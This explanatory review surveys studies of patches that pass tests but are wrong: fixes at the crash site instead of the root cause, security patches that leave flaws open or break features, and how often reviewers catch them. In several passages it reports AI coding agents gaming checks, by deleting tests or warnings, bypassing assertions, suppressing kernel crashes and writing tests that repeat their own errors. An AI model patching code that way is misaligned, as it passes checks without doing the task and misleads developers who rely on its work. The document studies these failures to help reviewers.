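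A reviewer could have more trouble noticing the deletion because the deleted feature was new. Reviewers usually compare the finished pull request with the existing project, and code that the pull request adds and then deletes does not appear in that comparison, even as removed lines. The reviewer would have to check the result against the pull request's description or read the agent's edits one by one. Wynter's study had no human reviewers, so it did not measure how often they would do this.

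An agent can also get rid of a failure by deleting the test, and Wynter cites earlier reports of agents doing so. However, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) found fewer deletions with agents among 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. The odds that a pull request deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when developers had worked with an agent as when there was no sign of one. Because the data cover only merged pull requests, they exclude deletions that reviewers noticed and rejected.

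## Fixes in the wrong place

A patch can keep every feature and still be wrong because it changes the code somewhere other than the root cause, like the fee patch that returns 0 whenever the total is 50. Crashes make such patches more likely, because a crash report shows the line where the program stopped, while the mistake that caused the crash may be in another function or file.

### From cause to crash

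In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) had 12 people repair real bugs by hand. The 27 bugs came from `find`, a Unix program that searches for files, and `grep`, which searches text. One of them made a version of `find` crash on the command `find . -regex '.*'`.

`find` works through the words of its command in order and keeps track of its position. After the word `-regex`, it expects a pattern. This is the faulty code in simplified form, with the line numbers of the real file:

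```
position = position + 1                         # line 1644
rate = estimate_match_rate(words[position])     # line 1645
```

The two lines are in the wrong order. Line 1644 moves the position from the pattern `.*` to the next word. This command has no next word, so line 1645 passes on a null pointer. At line 926, the function that estimates how often the pattern will match tries to read the missing text, and the program crashes.

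Swapping the two lines repairs the fault. A guard at line 926, which skips the reading when the pointer is null, also stops the crash, but the function still never receives the pattern. The guard also does nothing for commands that have the same fault and never crashed:

| Command | Text the function should read | Text it reads | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find . -regex '.*'` | `.*` | none | Crash | No crash, but no estimate for the pattern |
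| `find . -regex '.*' -print` | `.*` | `-print` | Estimate for the wrong text | Estimate for the wrong text |

`find` uses these estimates to decide which search criteria to apply first, so a wrong estimate may slow the search but should not change the list of files. A test that checks the list would therefore pass even if the estimate were wrong. Böhme and colleagues classed a null check of this kind as an incomplete fix. In languages with exceptions, catching the exception and continuing can hide a fault in the same way.

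### When a patch away from the fault is correct

The location of a patch doesn't settle whether it is right. Three bugs from the same experiment show the possibilities:

| Bug | Patch | Where it acts | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find -regex` crashes | Check for a null pointer before reading the text | At the crash, far from the cause | No |
| `grep` crashes on some characters in brackets | Replace a bad table position with an arbitrary one | In the right function | No |
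| `find -mtime -2` lists the wrong files | Pass the original text to a second function call | Away from the code that causes the problem | Yes |

`grep` crashed when a search such as `[äö]` contained characters longer than one byte. The program stored each character in two variables. For these characters, one held the right value and the other held −1, which the program used as a position in a table. The correct patch uses the variable with the right value. Substituting an arbitrary value changes the same expression and also prevents the crash, but `grep` still handles the characters incorrectly.

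The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, but it listed those exactly two days old. A function that checked for the minus sign also moved past it, and `find` called this function twice, so the second call received only the 2. The developers' reference fix saves the position before the first call and restores it afterwards. The repair tool Relifix gave the second call the original text. Both patches are correct, though neither changes the function that skips the sign.

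For 18 of the 27 bugs, Böhme and colleagues found at least one correct repair that was conceptually different from the reference fix. Only 200 of the 290 patches participants submitted changed any statement that explained the bug. A reviewer who insisted that every patch change the faulty line would therefore reject some good patches.

Rejecting every null check would be a mistake too. Another `find` crash happened when the user omitted the name of a reference file. It was correct to check for the missing name immediately after moving to it, but not to check only in the function that prints the error message, because the null pointer could still get through on other code paths. A reviewer has to ask whether the bad value can still arise after the patch, and what else would use it.

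### What the diff leaves out

Reviewers usually read a patch as a diff, which shows the changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. If a patch sets a wrong limit, the error is at least visible in the diff. A diff of the guard in `find` would show line 926 and its neighbours but not lines 1644 and 1645, more than 700 lines further down. The reviewer would see only a sensible-looking precaution against missing text. To find the error, they would have to ask why the text was missing, look up the function's callers and follow the value back to its source.

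Diagnosing a bug can take longer than writing the patch. Participants in the experiment spent an average of 32 minutes on diagnosis and 16 minutes on repair. A typical diagnosis cited ten statements, and most bugs involved several separate stretches of code, usually in different functions or files. In one `grep` crash, the program wrote past the end of an array and damaged other memory, but crashed only later, in a distant part of the code. Participants found this bug very difficult to diagnose, although allocating more memory was enough to repair it.

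The chain can be longer still in the Linux kernel. *KernelDiag* (2026), which presents an agent for diagnosing kernel crashes, describes a crash in the ext4 file system. The kernel failed while recording where part of a file was stored, because the recorded range ended before it began. The agent traced the bad range to damaged metadata that the kernel had accepted when it mounted the disk. Adding a check where the range is recorded would still let the kernel mount disks with damaged metadata.

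A reviewer could check the patch against an explanation like this. People and language models rated the agent's explanations favourably, but those ratings don't show that the explanations help reviewers reject wrong patches. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of how kernel bugs are found and repaired, tools can already remove duplicate crash reports and rank the rest, but finding the root cause still depends on experts.

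### Hand-written patches

In an experiment by Böhme and colleagues, eleven professional software engineers and one researcher tried to fix bugs with a bug report, a failing test and whatever debugging tools they wanted. Of their 290 patches, 282 made the failing test pass, but only 182 were correct, so 100 of the 282 plausible patches (35%) were wrong.

Two researchers spent about two days reviewing the patches and called one wrong only if they could give a reason. They sorted the 108 wrong patches, including the eight that failed the test, as follows:

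| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked | 60 |
| Repaired the bug only in part | 22 |
| Treated the symptom | 19 |
| Changed something that should have stayed as it was, such as an outside library | 7 |

The figure of 19 probably understates how many patches acted in the wrong place, because some were counted in other categories. The null check in `find -regex` counts as a partial repair, not as treating the symptom. A guard in `grep` that skipped an unset variable counts as a regression, because it stopped the function from removing trailing slashes from directory names.

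Most participants understood the bugs. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis, yet more than a third of the patches were wrong. So knowing the root cause doesn't guarantee a correct patch, and a reviewer can't approve a patch merely because its description names the right cause.

### Kernel patches that stop the crash

Syzkaller found many of the known kernel bugs by feeding the kernel unusual inputs until it crashed. Each of its reports contains an input that triggers the crash but usually no description of what should have happened. Researchers therefore tend to count a patch as successful if the input no longer crashes the kernel, which is a weak test.

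Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, built a system called RGym to run such tests on 143 memory errors. For each patch, 26 virtual machines ran the crashing input repeatedly for ten minutes. The researchers then inspected 31 randomly chosen patches by GPT-4o that had stopped the crash:

| Verdict | Meaning | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibly correct | Behaves like the reference fix, as far as the researchers could tell | 10 (32%) |
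| Helpful | Changes the right functions but does not properly address the root cause | 7 (23%) |
| Wrong | Stops the crash but has little or nothing in common with the reference fix | 14 (45%) |

The last verdict relies on similarity to the reference fix. Since most of the `find` and `grep` bugs had more than one kind of correct repair, a few of the 14 patches may also be correct. The researchers also could not confirm that the 10 best patches were right in every case.

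*kAgent* (2025) reports similar results from an inspection of 79 patches that its repair agent generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro: 26 were plausibly correct, 12 were helpful and 41 were incorrect. One bug triggered a warning because the code did not handle a particular case. The developers added the case, whereas the agent deleted the warning and left it to the default case. *Code Researcher* (2025) describes a networking crash in which another kernel agent did not detect that the kernel was truncating large port numbers.

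Newer models stop more crashes. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 534 kernel bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5, since followed by newer versions, the agent stopped 74% of the crashes and produced a patch equivalent to the reference fix for 20% of the bugs. A language model judged equivalence and required the same structure and logic, so it could reject valid patches that fixed the bug differently. The share of bugs with a valid patch therefore lies between 20% and 74%.

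Huang and colleagues found three common faults in the patches that were not equivalent. Some patches returned early to avoid the failing check. Others replaced a bad value with a valid one, so the kernel no longer reported an error. The rest prevented the crash but left related data or error handling inconsistent.

Letting an agent test its patches may encourage fixes in the wrong place. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58% of crashes without testing and 75% when it could check whether the crash still occurred. The share of patches equivalent to the reference fix stayed at 15%, and the agent was no better at choosing the functions that the developers had changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the additional patches merely suppress the crash. Others could be valid repairs that differ from the reference fix, so the experiment doesn't show how many are wrong.

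### A maintainer's review of compiler patches

Compiler bugs come with stronger tests. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 229 bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of components for compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. The compiler crashed in 160 cases and produced code that gave wrong results in the other 69. On average, each bug had more than 700 regression tests for the affected component.

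The researchers ran five models in two agents, the general-purpose mini-SWE-agent and their own llvm-autofix-mini. An active LLVM maintainer then reviewed every patch that passed the tests and marked it valid if it was sound and worth submitting to the project. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Valid patches with mini-SWE-agent | Valid patches with llvm-autofix-mini |
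|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 19 (21%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 15 of 48 (31%) | 46 of 118 (39%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 21 (24%) | 12 of 33 (36%) |
| Qwen 3 Max | 20 of 56 (36%) | 30 of 82 (37%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33 of 89 (37%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Of the 518 plausible patches, 184 (36%) were valid. Averaged across models, the share was 29.8% for mini-SWE-agent and 37.1% for llvm-autofix-mini. Newer models may do better. Some of the invalid patches produce correct but slower code, so they are not overfitting patches in the strict sense.

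Unlike the RGym inspection, this review did not depend on similarity to the reference fix. The maintainer thought one of GPT-5's patches produced better code than the developers' own.

Patches for crashes were valid less often than patches for wrong results. With GPT-5 and llvm-autofix-mini, 29 of 91 crash patches were valid, compared with 17 of 27 patches for wrong results. This is likely because a patch can pass a crash test by avoiding the crash, while a test for wrong results also checks what the compiled code does.

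The maintainer found three categories of mistake, which Zheng and colleagues illustrate with examples:

- **ChangeAssert.** An assertion stops the program when a condition that should always hold turns out to be false. These patches weaken the assertion, alter a function it uses, or leave the code before reaching it. DeepSeek V3.2 inserted an exit just above an assertion, using exactly the opposite condition, so the assertion could no longer fail.
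- **WrongLocalization.** These patches change the wrong file or function. GPT-5 added a null check in `FunctionAttrs.cpp` when the fault was in `ValueTracking.cpp`.
- **WrongFix.** These patches are in the right place but don't solve the problem. Some work only for the tested code, some switch off the faulty component in certain situations, and some introduce new bugs.

Some of these examples would be easier to spot than others. DeepSeek's exit and the assertion it bypasses appear next to each other in the diff. A WrongFix patch by Qwen 3 Max has a comment calling it a specific fix for the test case. GPT-5's null check is more convincing because its comment gives technical reasons why the value might be null and describes the new behaviour as conservative. The diff doesn't show the file that contains the fault, so a reviewer would need to know that the value should not have been null.

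The agents made location errors even though the researchers had told them which component was faulty. With llvm-autofix-mini, GPT-5 found an average of 42% of the functions that the developers had changed. Reading more code doesn't always help. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined 24 bugs that the tool PatchAgent had failed to repair in ten attempts each. For nine of them, the language model had looked at the correct line early but then moved on to other code.

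### What is known about ordinary review

These inspections show that fixes in the wrong place are common and that a careful expert can find them. They don't provide a miss rate, because the inspectors' own judgment was the only standard for which patches were wrong. The inspectors were also looking for errors in patches they knew to be doubtful, and in the kernel studies they had the reference fix for comparison. No published experiment seems to have measured how many symptom fixes ordinary reviewers approve.

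Project records show that reviewers do catch some mistakes. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) followed Linux kernel mailing list discussions of crash repairs. Developers often revised their first patch several times, reviewers added requirements that the bug report had not mentioned, and the accepted patch often changed code far from the crash. In LLVM, fewer than half of the developers' own patches for the benchmark bugs passed review without further corrections.

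Other mistakes get through review. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines 26 security fixes in the Linux kernel that later needed another repair, and attributes some of them to developers who addressed the symptom rather than its cause. One patch did not properly fix a null-pointer crash, and the later repair added a lock, which prevents different parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. Another patch removed an assertion and created a flaw that let the kernel release the same memory twice.

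All 26 fixes had entered the kernel, so any reviewers who approved them had missed the problem. The collection contains only failures, and the mailing-list study tracks patches until they are accepted but doesn't establish which accepted patches were wrong. Neither can show what share of symptom fixes reviewers approve.

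## Security patches that leave the flaw open or break normal behaviour

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or make a program hang. A security patch can fail by leaving the vulnerability open, or by closing it but breaking behaviour that legitimate users rely on.

### One vulnerability, several patches

JavaMelody, a monitoring tool for Java web applications, has a page that lists visitors' network addresses. A faulty version printed each address exactly as it arrived:

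```
write(remoteAddr);
```

An attacker could send a false address containing a script, and the browser of anyone who opened the page would run it. This kind of attack is called cross-site scripting. A correct patch encodes the address first:

```
write(htmlEncodeButNotSpace(remoteAddr));
```

SeqTrans, a neural network trained on earlier security fixes, generated a patch that replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays as text and does not run. Other tools skipped or deleted the line that outputs the addresses, which also stops the attack but leaves the addresses off the page. Those tools' patches passed because one test checked for the attack and none checked that the address still appeared.

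Tests can also miss a patch that leaves the flaw open, because a test for a vulnerability usually tries only one attack. A patch can block that attack and still allow a variation. For example, it might reject any file path containing `../` but accept the same characters in encoded form.

Generated security patches that pass the tests often leave the flaw open or break normal behaviour. In *APR4Vul*, Bui, Paramitha and colleagues (2024) ran nine general repair tools and SeqTrans on 79 Java vulnerabilities and inspected the patches that passed the tests. On average, nearly 73% of these patches removed the vulnerability, but only 44% also kept the program working. So about 27% left the flaw open, and about 29% closed it but broke something else.

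### Seventy-two students judge 34 patches

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) tested whether people notice these errors. The participants were computer science master's students in Amsterdam, 72 of whom gave valid answers. More than half had used Java in university projects, but 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities. They received 90 minutes of training on vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools.

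The experiment used seven real vulnerabilities and seven tools, SeqTrans and six general ones. For each vulnerability, the students' code editor highlighted the faulty line and showed four or five patches, each from a different tool. The students had to rate each patch as wrong, partially correct or correct, and then adopt one per vulnerability.

Three experts had already inspected the patches and agreed on a label for each. A partially correct patch removes the vulnerability but may cause other errors, so it also counts as overfitting. The experts used "wrong" for patches that clearly failed. Some of these changed the program's behaviour drastically, so the label "wrong" doesn't always mean that the flaw was still open.

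The researchers state that all 34 patches passed the tests. There is some doubt about the seven from SeqTrans, because only two of that tool's patches had passed every test in the evaluation of ten tools.

The totals below come from adding up the published votes for each patch:

| Experts' label | Patches | Students called them wrong | Partially correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 | 828 (67%) | 286 (23%) | 127 (10%) |
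| Partially correct | 10 | 547 (75%) | 134 (18%) | 49 (7%) |
| Correct | 7 | 284 (56%) | 114 (22%) | 113 (22%) |

These percentages don't all match the averages Papotti and colleagues report. In the paper, the students identified 43.33% of wrong patches as wrong, whereas the votes work out to 67%. The other averages are close. The students identified 24.32% of correct patches as correct, compared with 22% here, and called 10.89% of wrong patches correct, compared with 10% here.

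The vote table has two other oddities. It records 73 votes for each patch, one more than the number of participants. It also gives identical votes for two different patches by the tool TBar, one correct and one wrong. Leaving out both patches would change each percentage for wrong and correct patches by at most five points.

The students missed the error in about one in ten votes on wrong patches. If partially correct patches also count as wrong, they missed it in 176 of 1,971 votes, or 9%. These low miss rates are less reassuring because the students also rejected correct patches 56% of the time, or 78% if a verdict of "partially correct" counts as a rejection.

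The students in Papotti and colleagues' study had some ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones, though not much. They called the patch correct in 22% of votes on correct patches and 9% of votes on wrong ones. Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones and that code review is an effective filter. The first conclusion would also hold if the students had rejected every patch, so comparing the two percentages is a better test of their judgement.

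Despite the low miss rate, most of the students' approvals were mistakes. Of their 289 verdicts of "correct", only 113 (39%) were for correct patches.

### Which patches fooled the most students

Students voted "correct" slightly more often for wrong patches than for partially correct ones (10% against 7%). Most of this difference comes from SeqTrans, whose six wrong patches got 14% "correct" votes, compared with 8% for the eleven wrong patches from general tools. All the partially correct patches came from general tools, so the experiment gives little reason to think that either error is harder to notice than the other.

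The votes varied more between individual patches. One vulnerability, in the Spring web framework, allowed path traversal, in which an attacker uses a specially written file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. All five patches for it were wrong:

| Tool | Called wrong | Called partially correct | Called correct | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardumen | 58 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| jGenProg | 57 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
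| jKali | 63 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| TBar | 33 | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| SeqTrans | 40 | 22 | 11 | 22 |

jKali works by removing code, and nobody called its patch correct, which fits the idea that visible deletions are easier to reject. TBar, which applies templates for common repairs, misled 15 of 73 voters (21%).

For the JavaMelody vulnerability, the students gave more "correct" votes to the better patches. The two patches that deleted code got four or five each. TBar's patch, which encoded the address for JavaScript instead of HTML, got 12, although the experts had labelled it only partially correct. SeqTrans's correct patch got 29, but that was only 40% of the votes on it.

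Students did much worse when the correct repair was a deletion. Apache Commons Compress, a library for archive files, had a loop that a malicious file could keep running indefinitely. The loop did nothing useful because it contained only a commented-out line, and three tools correctly removed it. Students cast 219 votes on these patches, 123 for "wrong" and only 48 for "correct". One student objected that necessary code was missing, while another recognised that the deleted code was useless.

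TBar changed the same loop's condition from `i < this.rcount` to `i == this.rcount`. The experts labelled this patch wrong, and 62 of 73 voters agreed. The new condition makes little sense, but the loop did nothing, so it isn't clear what the patch breaks. If it is harmless, those 62 votes were false rejections. The labels involved some judgment, as the three experts had agreed on only about 75% of patches, on average, before they discussed their differences.

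### Why adoption overstates the misses

The adoption figures make the students look much worse. Of 511 adoptions, 281 (55%) were of wrong patches, 81 of partially correct ones and 149 of correct ones. (The published table lists 20 more partially correct adoptions for one vulnerability than its own columns add up to, and this total uses the columns.)

But the students had to adopt a patch even when every available one was wrong, as was the case for two of the vulnerabilities. These two account for 146 of the 281 wrong adoptions. Students gave their patches only 76 "correct" votes, so in at least 70 of the 146 adoptions, the student had not called the patch correct. With the path traversal bug, for instance, 28 students adopted TBar's patch although only 15 thought it was correct.

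A third vulnerability had four partially correct patches and a wrong one from SeqTrans. Most students, 45 of 73, adopted the wrong one.

Only four vulnerabilities had a correct patch to choose. The last column shows how many of the 73 adoptions would have been correct, on average, if students had picked at random:

| Vulnerability | Correct patches available | Correct adoptions | Expected by chance |
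|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting in JavaMelody | 1 of 4 | 45 | 18 |
| Information disclosure in UAA, a login service | 2 of 5 | 30 | 29 |
| Endless loop in Commons Compress | 3 of 5 | 43 | 44 |
| Unsafe loading of data in XStream | 1 of 5 | 31 | 15 |

The students clearly beat chance on two vulnerabilities and matched it on the other two. An average across all seven would hide this.

The order of the patches may also have affected which ones students adopted. Papotti and colleagues calculated how often students would have adopted the patch in each position if they had gone down the list and taken the first one that looked right. The actual numbers differed, and the researchers suggest that students favoured earlier patches. However, students adopted the first patch less often than predicted and the last one more often, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the top of the list.

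### The effect of calling a tool a security tool

Until this point, the students believed that all seven tools were general, yet they adopted SeqTrans's patches more often than any other tool's, 185 times out of 511. Six of its seven patches were wrong, and those six account for half of all wrong adoptions. Papotti and colleagues speculate that SeqTrans's patches contain patterns that people find convincing. This would make sense for a tool that learns from human security fixes, but the experiment didn't test it.

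The researchers then told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their choices. They truthfully named SeqTrans to one group and falsely named a general tool to the other.

In both groups, more students adopted the patches of the supposed security tool. Their switches often brought no improvement or made things worse. In the group with the true label, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another, and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one. Papotti and colleagues attribute the switching to authority bias, the tendency to trust a source because it seems expert.

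The group with the false label switched in a larger share of the cases where it could. But many students in both groups never switched, and the statistical test did not establish that the two labels had the same effect.

No group reconsidered its choices without a label, so some of the switching may have come from having a second chance. A second chance wouldn't easily explain why the students moved towards the labelled tool, though. The analysis covers changes in adoption but not in verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the label raised the miss rate.

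Developers may underestimate this effect. Papotti and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9 of 103 developers said that a tool's reputation might influence whether they trusted its patches. They also recommend that developers' training on such tools cover how often the tools are wrong.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

The students knew that they were looking at vulnerabilities, but in ordinary review people may not think about security at all. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured how much difference thinking about it makes. They asked 150 people, most of them working developers, to review 160 lines of new Java code for registering users on a website, and told them to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests.

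The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. If a database operation failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can now break quickly.

One of the four groups received no special instructions, and the other three were told to focus on security. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist. One used a general checklist of 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the code, and the other used a tailored checklist of seven questions, all relevant.

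| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues summarise the result as an eightfold increase in the likelihood of finding a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of finds to misses between groups. The detection rates rose about fifteenfold for the logged password and about threefold for MD5.

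The checklists made no significant difference. More than half the participants given seven questions written for this particular code still missed the logged password. In the group with no special instructions, those who missed it often said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. The only person in that group who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Participants who missed the MD5 flaw usually said they lacked the knowledge, which an instruction to pay attention can't fix.

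These vulnerabilities were in new code, not in failed repairs. Someone reviewing a security patch normally knows which vulnerability it is supposed to remove, so they are probably more like the instructed groups. But a reviewer who concentrates on whether the attack still works may pay less attention to whether the program still works, and may object to more patches that are fine. The experiment couldn't measure either effect, because every participant reviewed the same code, which contained both vulnerabilities.

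### Patches written by language models

The tools in the Amsterdam experiment are now old. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) analysed 319 patches that a newer model generated for 64 vulnerabilities from the same Java collection. The model was a version of Gemini Flash, which the paper calls 2.0 in some places and 3.0 in others. It received the vulnerable code and the type of vulnerability, and had to return a complete corrected version without running any tests.

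Al-Maamari compiled each patched program, ran a test that attempted the attack, and ran the project's full test suite:

| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Blocked the attack and passed the full suite | 79 (24.8%) |
| Passed the full suite but did not block the attack | 33 (10.3%) |
| Blocked the attack but failed the full suite | 1 (0.3%) |
| Failed both | 164 (51.4%) |
| Did not compile | 42 (13.2%) |

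The average score was 0.832 for preserving functionality and 0.251 for security. The model was much better at preserving functionality than at blocking attacks, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. The functionality score is the proportion of tests passed, so a patch that fails one test in a thousand scores 0.999. A patch that doesn't block the attack gets 0 for security, however close it came.

The 33 patches in the second row are the most relevant to reviewers. If a project has no test for the attack, a reviewer would see these patches alongside the 79 that worked. Of those 112 patches, 29% would leave the vulnerability open. The problem was worst for faults in permissions, where 35% of the patches passed the full suite without blocking the attack.

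Only one patch blocked the attack and visibly broke something else, but others may have broken normal behaviour undetected. Al-Maamari relied on tests, and the patches that removed JavaMelody's addresses would also have passed. The 79 successful patches are therefore plausible but not necessarily correct. When Bui and colleagues inspected the older tools' plausible patches by hand, they found that many had closed the flaw but broken normal behaviour.

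The language model may make this mistake less often than tools that rely on deletion. Al-Maamari found only four patches that had removed too much functionality. However, TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* describes an analysis in which 20.1% of AI-generated security patches fixed the vulnerability but changed how the application behaved, and only 26% had no problems. As a news report, it deserves less weight than the studies.

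In Al-Maamari's experiment, the model's success rate also depended heavily on the type of vulnerability. The model fixed 45% of endless loops but none of the input validation faults. Fixing those faults requires knowing what counts as valid input for the particular program, and a reviewer needs the same knowledge to judge the patch. The experiment included no reviewers, so it didn't test whether these patches are also the hardest to judge.

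### Developers who repair vulnerabilities with a model

Developers often use a model to help write a patch, then decide for themselves when it is finished. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) have designed an experiment at the University of Trento to study this. They focus on what they call fake fixes, patches that pass the visible functional tests but fail a security test. Some of the security tests are hidden from participants and use different attacks from the visible ones.

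The researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers to repair vulnerabilities in Python programs. Each developer will complete four main tasks, two with a language model and two without, and will have up to 30 minutes per task. The researchers expect the model to make people faster but also to produce more fake fixes.

They first ran a pilot with eight doctoral students, GPT-4o mini and a limit of 20 minutes:

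| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Also passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

Both fake fixes came from people working without the model, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. But two cases are too few to mean much, because if fake fixes were equally likely with or without the model, both would come from the group without it about a quarter of the time.

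Some participants' comments do support the researchers' concern. They said they didn't understand the vulnerabilities well and trusted the model's answers with little checking. Biolo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped them from relying on it too much.

In the pilot, the finished patches were tested, but participants did not judge them, so it did not measure how often people miss errors. The full experiment will also record how helpful people found the model, but not whether they thought each patch was secure. No results from it had appeared by early December 2026.

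## Missed cases and side effects in patches by coding agents

Nopol changes a single condition, but a coding agent can edit any file in a project. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents' median patch size ranged from 61 changed lines for Devin to 495 for Claude Code. The median for human developers was 52. In a larger patch, the agent has more chances to leave something out or change something it shouldn't, and the reviewer has more to read.

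### Working from an issue

An agent usually starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or change request. Much of the evidence on agents' patches comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the developers' fix, and the benchmark then runs the developers' tests on the agent's patch, including at least one that failed before the fix (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that OpenAI chose after 93 developers screened the tasks for unfair tests.

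An issue often contains less detail than a test would. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10% of the issues lacked necessary information, such as the exact name or message the tests required.

The agent can write its own tests, but they may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the issue for the fee function specifies only that orders of exactly 50 should ship free. An agent could assume that this also waives the surcharge for heavy orders, return 0 whenever the total is 50, and add a test in which (50, 25) returns 0. The patch, the test and the agent's description would be consistent, and the reviewer could find the error only by knowing what the shop intended.

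More rounds of testing don't necessarily help. In the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the models also revised their failing patches using the test results. Wu and colleagues give the counts before and after:

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the held-back tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempt | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
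| GPT-4o | First attempt | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

After revision, each model had 22 more plausible patches. Claude had 8 more that passed both sets of tests and 14 more that passed only the generated ones, while GPT-4o had 9 and 13 more. So revision produced some good patches, but more that would mislead a reviewer who relied on the agent's tests.

### Four common errors

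The misread shipping issue is one of four errors that recur in agents' patches. The other three examples below come from real projects:

| Error | Example | Why the patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| One of several required changes is missing | A function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, crashed on some settings between 0 and 1. The patch corrected only part of the faulty code, so other settings in that range still cause an error. | The tests don't use those settings. |
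| A neighbouring case goes wrong | Django, a web framework, needed a new way to pass a database password to another program. The patch works only if the password is stored as text, not as a number. | The tests use only text passwords. |
| Behaviour changes elsewhere | A patch for Django writes session data in a format that an existing function can't read. | The benchmark doesn't run that function's tests. |
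| The agent misreads the issue | The shipping patch also drops the surcharge for heavy orders. | The agent's own test has the same error. |

In the first three cases, the reviewer would have to notice something the diff doesn't show. The scikit-learn diff contains only the places the agent found. The Django password patch lacks a call to `str()`, which converts a value to text, and nothing in the changed lines indicates that one is needed.

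The password error was also very common. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) found it in 25 patches by leading agents. A reviewer comparing several agents' patches for this issue could therefore have seen the same omission repeatedly and taken the agreement as a sign that the patches were right.

### Comparing 877 patches with the developers' fixes

Wang and colleagues studied 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three agents available by early 2025: CodeStory (311), LearnByInteract (301) and OpenHands (265).

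SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed, including the Django session patch. Running the full test suite before review would catch these errors.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that compares an agent's patch with the reference fix by differential testing. PatchDiff gives both patches and the surrounding code to the language model GPT-4o mini, which writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to filter out unpredictable results. PatchDiff found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference fix, and 215 of these had passed the full test suites.

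A difference from the reference fix isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect: broke something that had worked | 11 |
| Incorrect: resolved the issue only in part | 6 |
| Incorrect: added an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
| Incorrect: contained a plain coding mistake | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

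One of the 22 incorrect patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `Point2D` function creates a point and should reject imaginary coordinates. When the user switched off automatic evaluation, it rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) too. The check relied on `im(a)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate, and with evaluation off this always counted as true. The developers asked explicitly whether the imaginary part was zero. In simplified form, their check became:

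```
for c in coordinates:
    if im(c).is_zero is False:
        reject(c)
```

CodeStory's agent instead skipped the check when evaluation was off:

```
if evaluate:
    for c in coordinates:
        if im(c):
            reject(c)
```

Both versions accept (1, 2), but with evaluation off, the agent's version also accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate. PatchDiff exposed this by creating such a point. The new condition could look sensible to a reviewer, since skipping a calculation seems reasonable when evaluation is off. Wang and colleagues had to look up how `im` and `is_zero` worked before they understood the bug.

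Other errors were easier to see. One patch repeated a line that adds an item to a list, which left duplicates. Another included code to catch a type of error that it had not defined or imported.

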